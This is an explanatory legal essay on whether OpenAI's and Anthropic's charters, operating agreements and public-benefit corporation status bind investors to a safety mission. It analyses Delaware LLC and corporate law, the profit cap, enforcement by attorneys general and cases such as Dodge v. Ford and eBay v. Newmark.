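# Can a Charter Bind Investors? Fiduciary and Public-Benefit Duties in AI Companies

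## What it means for a company's charter to bind its investors

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to put a public mission ahead of their investors' returns. The best known is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which made that promise in 2019 when it created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has made a looser promise to balance its mission with investors' returns. Both are Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco, so Delaware and California law mostly determines how far courts will enforce these promises.

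A nonprofit can accept gifts and borrow, but it cannot sell shares. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees that opposed the company's later restructuring. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and wrote that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

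An investor who signs that agreement has probably given up the right to complain if the company withholds a product that would have made a fortune. Whether anyone can object if the company instead quietly drops the mission to please the investor is a separate legal question, which the investor's signature doesn't settle. The signature also didn't make the arrangement permanent. In the same announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", and in 2025 it replaced the whole structure. OpenAI had given its reason in a December 2024 post, *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, which said that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of capital it was now seeking.

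### Four kinds of company

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. In an ordinary for-profit corporation, the owners are stockholders, who hold shares, elect the directors and receive any profits the company pays out. The directors, acting as a board, manage the business or supervise the executives who do.

A nonprofit corporation may earn a great deal of money, but it has no owners to pay. Under OpenAI's founding certificate, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, OpenAI, Inc. has no capital stock, does not exist for anyone's private gain, and holds property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it dissolves, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another tax-exempt organisation or to a government for public use. The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities.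 Under the bylaws, the directors are also the only members, so they elect their own successors and no outsider has a vote.

The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, set its rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Delaware law gives them wide freedom to decide who manages the company and what duties its managers owe and to whom. OpenAI's for-profit business was an LLC in the years before 2025, and its operating agreement ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

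A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation with stockholders, whose directors must weigh other things besides the stockholders' money. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, lists what goes into the balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. As Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, points out, Delaware's directors need not put any of these ahead of the others, and the state's courts have yet to define what a proper balance requires. (The name is a trap. On California's registration form a "public benefit" corporation is a charity. OpenAI Group PBC and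 Anthropic, PBC are for-profit companies.)

### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

People who manage property or a business for others owe them a fiduciary duty, which consists mainly of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting for the people one serves and not for oneself. The classic American statement of this duty comes from *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case that Latsonas retells. Meinhard and Salmon had run a leased building together. As the lease neared its end, the landlord offered Salmon a better deal, which he took without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had a duty to tell Meinhard about the offer and give him a chance to share in it. Care means informing oneself and thinking before deciding. Delaware courts find a breach of care only in cases of gross negligence.

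Whom directors owe these duties to depends on the organization's legal form. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe them to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors of a charity owe them to its charitable purpose and therefore, according to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI, to the public, which that purpose is meant to benefit.

Courts, however, defer to directors when enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. To overcome that presumption, a stockholder has to show something worse than an unwise decision, such as a personal conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence.

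The rule protects a board whether it holds back a product because a disaster would ruin the company's reputation or releases it because competitors are close behind. Even an ordinary corporation can therefore do a good deal for a mission, provided its directors can connect their actions to the company's long-run interest. Because the rule protects either choice, it is also hard to force directors to do anything for a mission.

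### Two documents called a charter

American lawyers call a company's certificate of incorporation its charter. It is a public filing that legally binds directors and can be amended only through a formal procedure. The word has this meaning on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, a standard government form, which gives the company's exact name "as specified in its charter". OpenAI also meant the certificate when it described its planned restructuring and promised that "our PBC charter" would make the mission guide safety decisions.

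The OpenAI Charter, by contrast, is a statement of principles that the organisation published in 2018. OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. People who argue that OpenAI is legally different from other companies most often quote the Charter's statement that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

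A company's public statement that it owes a fiduciary duty to humanity has legal force only where a legal instrument adopts it. In 2019, investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI LP's obligation to the OpenAI Charter ahead of their returns, which made the Charter part of a contract. The 2025 restructuring replaced this with a weaker commitment. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. But the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it would have to be for the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it to be legally binding. An attorney general might hold OpenAI to its commitment, but a stockholder or rival laboratory would have little legal basis for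 doing so.

Whoever writes a policy document can also restate it. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles for the company. They omit the 2018 text's fiduciary line and its promise to stop competing, although Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further. He did not repeal the 2018 text, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but he didn't need a filing, a vote or anyone's consent to publish a different list beside it.

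Certificates change too, though more slowly. The 2015 certificate gave OpenAI, Inc. the purpose of funding research, development and distribution of AI technology, and of open-sourcing that technology "when applicable". By 2025, the purpose clause, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, was about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The directors who ran the nonprofit were also its only members, so they alone could vote on rewording its purpose.

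### Four things "bind" can mean

People who ask whether a charter binds investors may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same company.

1. Protection: can investors sue because the company gave up profit for its mission?
2. Duty: must the managers put the mission first, or are they merely free to?
3. Standing: does anyone who cares about the mission have the right to bring a claim when the managers fail it?
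4. Permanence: can investors change the terms?

Protection is the easiest to get. The 2019 investor agreements gave it by contract. The PBC form gives much of it by statute, since a stockholder can hardly complain that directors weighed the public benefit when the law told them to. But shielding directors from suit when they favour the mission doesn't oblige them to favour it, so a company could have complete protection and never use it.

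To create a duty, a charter must state what comes first and when. The mission-only clause in OpenAI Group PBC's certificate is the clearest example at an AI company. Its terms follow the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On all other issues, including pricing and lobbying, directors balance competing interests.

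If no one is willing to sue to enforce a duty, compliance is close to voluntary. At a charity, as Latsonas explains, donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to have the money used as they expected, and enforcement falls largely to the state attorney general. In OpenAI's case, a press release from the Delaware attorney general's office, on Delaware News (2025), describes the attorney general as the representative of "all of humanity". In a public benefit corporation (PBC), stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit. Not For Private Gain objected that this leaves enforcement to people with "strong financial incentives to tip that balance away from public benefit". The objection has force, although the stockholders may include a foundation or an employee sympathetic to the public benefit.

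Sources disagree on whether an attorney general can also enforce the duties of a PBC's directors. Latsonas thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue. Not For Private Gain takes the narrower view that attorneys general supervise nonprofits, and reach OpenAI Group PBC through the nonprofit's powers over it and through OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to the two states. The narrower view fits the PBC statute better, because the statute mentions only stockholders in its provision on suits over how directors balance interests.

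Whether a charter's commitments last depends on who holds the votes, which companies usually allocate through special shares. OpenAI's nonprofit holds shares that let it appoint the PBC's directors, and Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect a majority of its board. Neither arrangement changes what the directors owe once they are in office. A director elected by Anthropic's trust must balance the same three interests as one elected by the stockholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). If the trust disagrees with the directors, it has to go to the trouble of removing them.

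Even when a charter protects a company against investors' votes, they can still influence it without outvoting anyone if it needs their money. Investors in OpenAI's for-profit did not control the nonprofit's board, but that board unanimously approved the 2025 terms, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after the company had concluded that it could not raise what it needed on the old ones. Whether the board was right that the company needed new terms is open to argument.

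### OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: OpenAI's founders incorporate OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes the OpenAI Charter.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that the nonprofit controls. An LLC later takes over its role.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic as a Delaware PBC.
- 2023: Anthropic creates its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company and the power to elect some of its directors.
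- December 2024: OpenAI proposes to turn its for-profit into a PBC that would run the business, leaving the nonprofit to charitable work in fields such as health care and education.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes a different version of that plan. OpenAI Group PBC replaces the LLC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint its directors. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%.
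- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

OpenAI could not complete its October 2025 restructuring on its own authority. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and allowed it in exchange for 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026). They had this leverage because a charity was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure.

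Anthropic is a single corporation with no nonprofit parent. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) contrasted this structure with OpenAI's for investors before the listing. The structure makes Anthropic simpler to own and analyse, but it also means that no charity's assets are at stake in the company's control, and an attorney general has no comparable power over it. Anthropic's promise depends on the PBC statute, its certificate and the LTBT, which now have to work with a very large number of public investors. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and early trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

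### Three hypothetical decisions

The legal instruments are easiest to compare when applied to the same facts. The three decisions below are invented, and the company in them could have any of the forms described above.

In Decision A, the board refuses to release a finished model because it thinks the model is too dangerous, although the company's own staff forecast that it will earn $10 billion in a year. Investors sue for the lost profit. This case mainly tests whether the directors are protected, and the outcome may depend heavily on the reasons they wrote down. The board of an ordinary corporation would be wise to record its worries about lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation, because these all affect the stockholders' own interests. If the directors instead record that the safety of humanity outweighed $10 billion of the stockholders' money, they need a legal instrument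 that permits that judgment.

In Decision B, the safety staff test a model and recommend delaying its release. The directors read the recommendation but release the model anyway because they are worried about a competitor. Revenue rises and the investors are delighted, so the directors don't need protection from investors' suits. The remaining questions are whether the directors broke a duty and whether anyone who didn't profit can take them to court. The business judgment rule now works against the mission, since these directors informed themselves and may sincerely believe that release was best. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle step in at OpenAI if, for commercial reasons, the nonprofit's safety committee failed to halt a dangerous release. They could do so only if someone discovered those reasons.

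In Decision C, a buyer who openly intends to drop the mission and run the company for profit alone bids far more than the shares would otherwise fetch. Gadinis gave Ortutay a real case for comparison, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Gadinis said this is the situation a public benefit charter "is trying to avoid". Delaware law gives an ordinary board more room to refuse than Gadinis suggests, at least until it has decided to sell the company. Gadinis's point about the pressure to sell is stronger. A PBC's directors may lawfully weigh the loss of the mission against the price, but they may still choose to sell. If they refuse, the buyer can turn to whoever has the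 votes to replace them.

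## Operating agreements that put a mission above investors' returns

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's promise to put its mission first rested mainly on contract. Investors bought interests in a limited partnership, and later in an LLC, under agreements that ranked the mission above profit. The argument that such an agreement binds investors has four premises:

1. An LLC may exist for a purpose other than profit.
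2. The operating agreement binds everyone who takes an interest in the company, even without a signature.
3. The agreement may reduce or remove the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe to investors.
4. Courts enforce what the agreement provides.

If all four hold, an investor has no legal ground to demand that returns come first. The agreement needs further terms to create a duty to the mission and to give someone standing to enforce it.

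### Purpose and signature

Section 18-106 of Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets an LLC carry on any lawful business, purpose or activity, "whether or not for profit", except banking. A member therefore can't argue that giving up profit is contrary to the nature of an LLC. But the section doesn't require an LLC to put a mission first, and it equally permits one to drop its mission and sell advertising.

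Under section 18-101, the agreement binds members, managers and assignees (people who have acquired a member's interest) whether or not they sign it. If an employee sells a stake to an investment fund, the mission clause binds the fund even if it never signs. However, the rule binds people only as holders of an interest. Microsoft, for example, owned part of OpenAI's LLC and also sold it computing power. The operating agreement governed Microsoft as an owner, but its rights as a supplier depended on separate contracts.

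*Elf Atochem N. America, Inc. v. Jaffari* (1999), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, is the leading case on how strictly Delaware courts enforce these agreements. Elf, a chemicals manufacturer, paid $1 million for 30% of an LLC that was to sell a less polluting coating to the aerospace industry. Elf later sued the coating's inventor, Cyrus Jaffari, who managed the LLC, in Delaware. Its claims included an allegation that he had taken company funds for personal use. The operating agreement required all disputes to be arbitrated or litigated in California, but Elf argued that the LLC had never signed it, so claims on the LLC's behalf could proceed in Delaware. The court disagreed because it regarded the members as the real parties and the LLC as "simply their joint business vehicle". It held Elf to the California clause even for claims of disloyalty.

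The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, has since applied the same rule in the other direction, letting an LLC enforce a clause on legal fees in an agreement the LLC had not signed, according to the National Law Review's *Even if You Don't Sign on the Dotted Line* (2014).

*Elf Atochem* supports a mission clause only indirectly, because the dispute was about where to sue and Elf had signed the agreement. The court did adopt a broader principle, that an agreement fails only where it conflicts with a mandatory provision of the statute, and it thought such provisions would mostly protect outsiders. But it said it was applying this principle to the case at hand "without expressing any views more broadly".

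OpenAI began with a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners mostly just invest. The same reasoning applies to this form. The court in *Elf Atochem* noted that the LLC statute copies much of its wording from the partnership statute, and the Delaware Code gives "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in both forms. A law review article, *Elimination of Fiduciary Duties* (2006), also treats fiduciary duties in both as defaults that the parties can contract out of.

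### What managers owe when the agreement is silent

Managers' fiduciary duties are generally mandatory in a Delaware corporation, but in LLCs and limited partnerships they are defaults that the agreement can change. In *What is the Practical Importance of Default Rules*, Manesh describes this as the fundamental difference between the two bodies of law. Section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code lets an operating agreement provide that duties are "expanded or restricted or eliminated".

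For a while it was unclear what duties an LLC's manager had if the operating agreement didn't specify them. In January 2012, in *Auriga v. Gatz*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held the manager of Peconic Bay, an LLC, liable to its minority investors. The court also stated that LLC managers owe duties of loyalty and care unless the agreement changes them, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Auriga Capital Corporation v. Gatz Properties, LLC* (2012) reported. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award that November, but it thought the lower court shouldn't have addressed the general question, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *Gatz Properties, LLC v. Auriga Capital Corp*. Peconic Bay's agreement already covered the manager's duties in transactions with its affiliates, and neither side had asked for a ruling on default duties. The Supreme Court therefore dismissed the lower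 court's statement as "dictum without any precedential value" (quoted in Delaware Business Court Insider, 2012), dictum being a judge's remark that the decision didn't depend on.

The Delaware General Assembly then settled the matter by adding fiduciary duties to the general rules that fill gaps in the LLC statute, effective 1 August 2013. Cozen O'Connor's *Delaware LLC Act Amended to Confirm Fiduciary Duties Exist* explains that managers and controlling members now owe care and loyalty to the company and its members unless the agreement provides otherwise.

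This default is awkward for a company with a mission, because its members include its investors. If the operating agreement only states a purpose, investors could still argue that the manager owes them loyalty and must pursue that purpose in ways that make them money. To rule that out, the drafter has to displace the investors' claim explicitly, and the statute leaves ample room to do so.

Section 18-1101 also allows an agreement to eliminate liability for breaching duties or the agreement itself. An agreement could therefore declare a duty to humanity but excuse the manager from paying damages for ignoring it.

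### How far courts hold investors to the text

An operating agreement that eliminates fiduciary duties still can't eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that the law reads into every contract, or excuse a bad-faith violation of it. An investor who can no longer sue for breach of fiduciary duty will usually claim a breach of this covenant instead.

A claim under the implied covenant of good faith is narrow, because the covenant doesn't apply if a judge finds that the agreement already covers the subject. The law firm Morris James (2018) describes the covenant as a way to fill gaps that neither side anticipated, based on the reasonable expectations that the agreement's express terms reveal. In the Oxbow Carbon LLC litigation, the Court of Chancery used the covenant to change how the proceeds of a forced sale would be divided, which affected when minority investors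 could force one. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling, as Law360's *Freedom Of Contract Is Fundamental To Delaware Law* (2019) recounts.

In a more recent case, investors received part of their merger proceeds as equity in VillageMD, a health-care company. After a write-down of roughly $12 billion related to VillageMD became public in early 2024, they sued, arguing that good faith had required an all-cash payment. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the case in April 2025. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (2026), Will found no gap in the LLC agreement and refused to let the plaintiffs use the implied covenant of good faith to reintroduce corporate-style duties.

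Courts read an agreement just as literally when it favours an investor. Invenergy, an energy company, made a large partial sale without the consent of Leaf, an investor whose LLC agreement set a target return for such a sale. The Delaware Supreme Court awarded Leaf the full target return, according to Troutman Pepper's *Del. High Court Awards $126M In Damages For Breach Of LLC Agreement*. An investor who negotiates a clear right to payment in a mission-driven LLC will probably get paid regardless of the mission.

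In January 2024 the same court restated the general attitude in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, a partnership case. It reversed a ruling that had struck down part of the agreement on public policy grounds. Delaware courts should hold sophisticated parties to their bargains "absent unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances", in the words quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation's *Cantor Fitzgerald LP v. Ainslie*. (The foundation had filed a brief asking for that result.)

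All of these disputes were about money between commercial parties, and none of the agreements ranked a mission above profit, so applying the cases to OpenAI requires some extrapolation. The extrapolation is small for Microsoft and the venture funds, which had lawyers and could have declined to invest. It is less certain for employees who received equity as pay. In *Sunder Energy v. Jackson* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court let stand a refusal to enforce an overbroad noncompete clause against a member of an LLC. The member had argued that there had been no negotiation and very little given in exchange, as Morris James (2024) reports. But a ban on working for competitors burdens a person far more than a warning that their equity may pay nothing, and I would not expect a court to treat the two alike.

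### OpenAI's terms from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI set out its terms in big purple boxes at the start of its paperwork for investors. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reproduces the text. Under these terms, the partnership existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and the general partner's duty to that mission and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner had no obligation to make one. The general partner could also put all the cash flow back into research without owing the limited partners anything.

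The disclaimer of any obligation to make a profit is probably the most damaging line for an investor hoping to sue, because it is definite and covers the expectation that the investor would ask a court to protect.

The precedence clause is harder to read as a duty. It resolves conflicts between the mission and an obligation to earn money, but it presupposes a duty to the mission without defining it. The 2019 partnership terms placed that duty on the general partner, which made the decisions. The later LLC agreement, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2025) in a May letter to the two attorneys general, calls it "the Company's duty". A company acts through its manager, so the change may have made no practical difference, but the new wording makes it less obvious that the manager would have to answer for a breach.

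Not For Private Gain reads the LLC agreement more generously, as a contract that gave the company the same duties as the nonprofit. The best support for that reading is the nonprofit's federal tax return. According to Aprill and colleagues, the return described a partnership agreement that required the partnership to put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing the other participants' profits. This is an instruction, so it goes further than the text in the purple boxes. But it concerns the partnership, and the LLC agreement may have been worded differently.

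The LLC agreement also warned investors that they could lose all their capital and that it would be wise to view an investment in OpenAI Global, LLC "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) takes this as evidence of an earnest wish not to look like an ordinary company. The warning's legal effect was more modest, because the investors were not donors and kept their contractual rights to a return. But an investor who had read it would struggle to persuade a judge that both sides had reasonably expected the company to maximize profits. The warning did not restrict the managers, who remained free to pursue revenue.

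#### The OpenAI Charter as a contract term

Section 18-101 allows an operating agreement to incorporate other writings about how the company conducts its business, so the drafters could make the OpenAI Charter part of the agreement with investors without copying out its text.

OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a rival that came close to building AGI. Until October 2025, if investors had objected to OpenAI keeping that promise, it could have cited the clause that put its mission above their returns. But the published terms gave outsiders no rights, so the rival would have had no claim under them if OpenAI had broken the promise. The line about a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity likewise helped OpenAI against its investors without giving the public a right to sue.

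The excerpts also don't specify which version of the OpenAI Charter applied. They refer to its principles without giving a date or explaining whether a later revision by OpenAI would change what investors had agreed to.

#### Who managed the company

Under section 18-402 of the Delaware Code, the members of an LLC manage it in proportion to their share of the profits, and those with more than 50% decide, unless the operating agreement names a manager. Aprill and colleagues infer from the tax return that the OpenAI nonprofit's interest was 50% or less, so this default could have prevented it from controlling the company on its own, as OpenAI planned.

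OpenAI avoided the problem by separating control from economic ownership. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was general partner of the partnership and manager of the LLC. Microsoft and the other investors could hold most of the economic value but had no vote on whether to release a model. The nonprofit's board could give orders, which a majority stockholder normally cannot do.

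Tax law also gave the nonprofit a reason to keep this control, because handing it to investors would have put its tax exemption at risk. Aprill and colleagues point to *St. David's Health Care System v. United States*, a 2003 case about a charity that had put its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company. The court was willing to presume that the partnership's work furthered charitable purposes if the charity retained control.

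### How the profit cap worked

Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) gives the example of someone who invested $10 million and, under the reported first-round cap of 100 times, could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits would otherwise be $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. If the share is $400 million, forty times the investment, the investor keeps all of it because it is below the cap.

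The economist Luigi Zingales, who co-hosts the podcast in which the example appears, called a hundredfold limit "almost infinite return". Rose Chan Loui, one of Aprill's co-authors, recalled thinking at first that the nonprofit would never receive any money under it. Both reactions are fair for the first round, but OpenAI planned lower caps for later investors, and the nonprofit starts receiving money sooner under a lower cap.

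The order of payment also mattered. Collins-Burke cites estimates from the market research firm Sacra that Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 50% until it had received another $92 billion. In that second phase, early investors and employees would receive 49% and the nonprofit 1%. On those figures, OpenAI would have to pay out about $17 billion to return Microsoft's capital and another $184 billion before Microsoft reached its cap. The nonprofit would receive about $1.8 billion of that $184 billion. These are second-hand numbers from a student paper that switches between revenue and profit, so they are a rough guide at best. If they are roughly right, the nonprofit might have waited a long time, even with a cap much lower than 100 times.

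As a legal term, the cap was stronger than the mission clause because a court could calculate whether an investor's returns exceeded it. The nonprofit had a contractual claim to the excess and a financial reason to press it. But the cap only determined how money was divided and gave no guidance on which models to release. An investor who had made ten times the original stake under a cap of 100 times wanted growth as much as any ordinary stockholder. OpenAI abolished the caps in the 2025 restructuring.

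### Withholding the $10 billion model

OpenAI's terms suited Decision A well, and investors who sued over the withheld model would probably lose.

The precedence clause and section 18-1101 are both obstacles to a claim that the manager was disloyal. Section 18-1101 protects a manager who relies in good faith on the operating agreement, unless the agreement provides otherwise. An investor claiming breach of contract must show that a term was broken, but the published terms promised no revenue. The implied covenant applies only where the agreement leaves a gap, and the parties had foreseen and written down that the company might never make a profit. The directors could even record fear for humanity as their real reason for acting.

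The cap would also reduce the claim. An investor who had already received the maximum would have lost nothing, because any further profit belonged to the nonprofit.

Investors could still win some suits. If emails showed that the directors withheld the model to help another company in which they held shares, the mission would be a pretext, and their reliance on the agreement would not be in good faith. An investor could also win, as Leaf did against Invenergy, if OpenAI distributed profits and paid the wrong people. Neither possibility gives investors a general right to force the release of a profitable model.

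### Releasing a model against safety advice

In Decision B, the directors release a model against the safety staff's advice. Hardly anyone but the nonprofit could complain under the operating agreement, and the nonprofit was in an odd position.

On paper, the nonprofit could act through OpenAI GP LLC to order a halt or replace the executives responsible. That would be effective if executives had released the model without the board's knowledge. But in Decision B, the nonprofit's own directors approved the release through the manager they control, so they would have to object to their own decision. If they wouldn't, the remaining remedy was the attorneys general's authority over the nonprofit, which comes from charity law, not the LLC agreement.

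In theory, a dissenting member could also have sued. The LLC statute lets a member sue on the company's behalf when its managers refuse to, or when asking them would be pointless. An employee with equity and strong views on safety might have been able to do this, if the employee was a member of the relevant entity and the operating agreement preserved the right to sue. The employee would then have had to explain how a release that raised the company's revenue had harmed it. An order stopping the release would have been more useful than damages, but the court would have had to issue it quickly.

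The directors would also have a decent defence on the merits. If they released early to stay ahead, they could quote the OpenAI Charter's statement that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence. Their critics could quote the Charter's warning against a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions.

Even a proven breach might have been ratified later. Under section 18-106, people with the power to approve an act, or to amend the agreement to permit it, can ratify an act that was void or voidable when the company took it. Their inaction or acquiescence may be enough. In some cases, a board with the power to amend the agreement could therefore ratify an act that had violated it.

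### Objections to relying on the agreement

There is good reason to doubt that a court could enforce a duty to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" in Decision B, because a judge would have to decide whether a particular release was good for the world. This problem matters much less in Decision A, where the judge needs to know only whether the manager had promised to pursue profit, and the agreement made clear that it had not. Vague wording therefore protects managers from investors but does little to constrain the managers.

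Better drafting can narrow the problem. An agreement can name someone to decide a question that no court could answer. OpenAI did this with AGI. Collins-Burke notes that the nonprofit's board was to determine when the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and commercial agreements would not cover it. An agreement can also specify events that a judge can verify. For example, a failed test could block a release until a named committee votes to approve it. The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop and assist was partly specific. It suggested as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, but it left the details for OpenAI to work out in case-by-case agreements.

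Another difficulty is that humanity was not a party to the contract. Delaware law (Section 18-101) allows an operating agreement to give rights to people who are not parties to it, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have used this option. It could have given an independent safety body the right to see test results and to seek a court order against a release. Investors and the board might have disliked that, since an outside body with a right to sue can be wrong or slow. But the published terms contain no such right because the drafters chose to leave it out, not because the LLC form required them to.

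The last objection is the hardest to answer, because OpenAI published only extracts. The certificate of formation that an LLC files with the state is short and formal, and the real rules are in the private operating agreement. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that the agreement setting out the nonprofit's management powers was not publicly available. The purple boxes referred readers for details to a section 6.4 that outsiders couldn't read. An operating agreement may also consist of several documents, so even a complete copy of the main text might omit a side agreement with a large investor.

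The agreement's secrecy did little to weaken the case against investors, who had the paperwork and were bound by it whether or not the public could read it. Secrecy mattered more to anyone who wanted to rely on the mission clause. The unpublished pages could have created a firm duty and a way to enforce it, but they could equally have excused the manager from liability, sent every dispute to private arbitration, or made the mission clause easy to amend.

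Not For Private Gain nevertheless asked the attorneys general to treat the LLC agreement as the minimum for OpenAI's new company. The new certificate would have to be at least as favourable to the mission, and the nonprofit's powers at least as strong. The attorneys general could demand a copy of the agreement and compare it with the new terms, but the public had only the extracts to judge whether those terms were weaker.

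## Directors' duties in ordinary and public benefit corporations

OpenAI's early investors bought into a partnership, a form in which the agreement can remove nearly every duty managers owe. Corporate directors can't contract out of their duty of loyalty so easily. Anthropic has been a corporation from the start, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, so how far either company may favour its mission now depends largely on what its directors owe stockholders. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that is easiest to understand by starting with the ordinary rule it modifies.

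### Dodge v. Ford

In 1916 Henry Ford, who held a majority of the Ford Motor Company's shares, stopped its special dividends although the company had a large cash surplus. He wanted to cut car prices and build an enormous new plant, and he said openly that the stockholders had made enough and that workers and customers should now benefit. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the company and had started making cars themselves, sued.

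In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and ordered the company to pay them about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to stop the new plant, because judges were not business experts and the expansion might well pay off. The company lost on dividends largely because Henry Ford was candid about his motives. A chief executive who had described cheaper cars as a way to sell more of them would have been much harder to beat in court.

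### The craigslist case

Delaware's closest equivalent is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (Chandler, 2010), which William Chandler, then the head of the state's Court of Chancery, decided after a nine-day trial. The case concerned craigslist, which ran the most-used classified advertising site in the United States from a Victorian house in San Francisco, with about 34 employees. It sold no advertising space and charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, regarded it as a community service, but it was an ordinary for-profit corporation.

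A third stockholder, Phillip Knowlton, wanted craigslist to charge for more of its listings and, when Newmark and Buckmaster resisted, looked for a buyer for his shares. eBay bought them in 2004 for $32 million, of which Knowlton received half and Newmark and Buckmaster a quarter each. That left Newmark with 42.6% of the company, Buckmaster with 29% and eBay with 28.4%.

eBay hoped to acquire the rest, and it had insisted on keeping the right to compete. Under the stockholders' agreement, if eBay opened a rival job-listings site in the United States, it would lose its veto over various corporate actions, but it would also become free to sell its craigslist shares to anyone. In June 2007 eBay launched such a site, called Kijiji. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, and Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, declined and offered to buy the remainder of craigslist instead. After six months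 of meetings with lawyers, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted three measures on New Year's Day 2008 and told eBay two days later.

One was a rights plan, or poison pill. If eBay bought even 0.01% more of the company, or any outsider reached 15%, stockholders would gain the right to buy two new shares for each one they held, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The prospect of so many new shares deters buyers, so in practice eBay could no longer sell its 28.4% to a single purchaser.

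Newmark and Buckmaster also staggered the board, so that only one of its three seats came up for election each year. eBay had previously been able to fill a seat by itself because craigslist used cumulative voting, which lets stockholders put all their votes on one candidate. With three seats open, eBay had 85.2 votes for every 100 shares outstanding and could give them all to one nominee. Newmark and Buckmaster had 214.8, but to take all three seats they had to split them among three candidates, at 71.6 each. With only one seat open each year, the majority would win every election.

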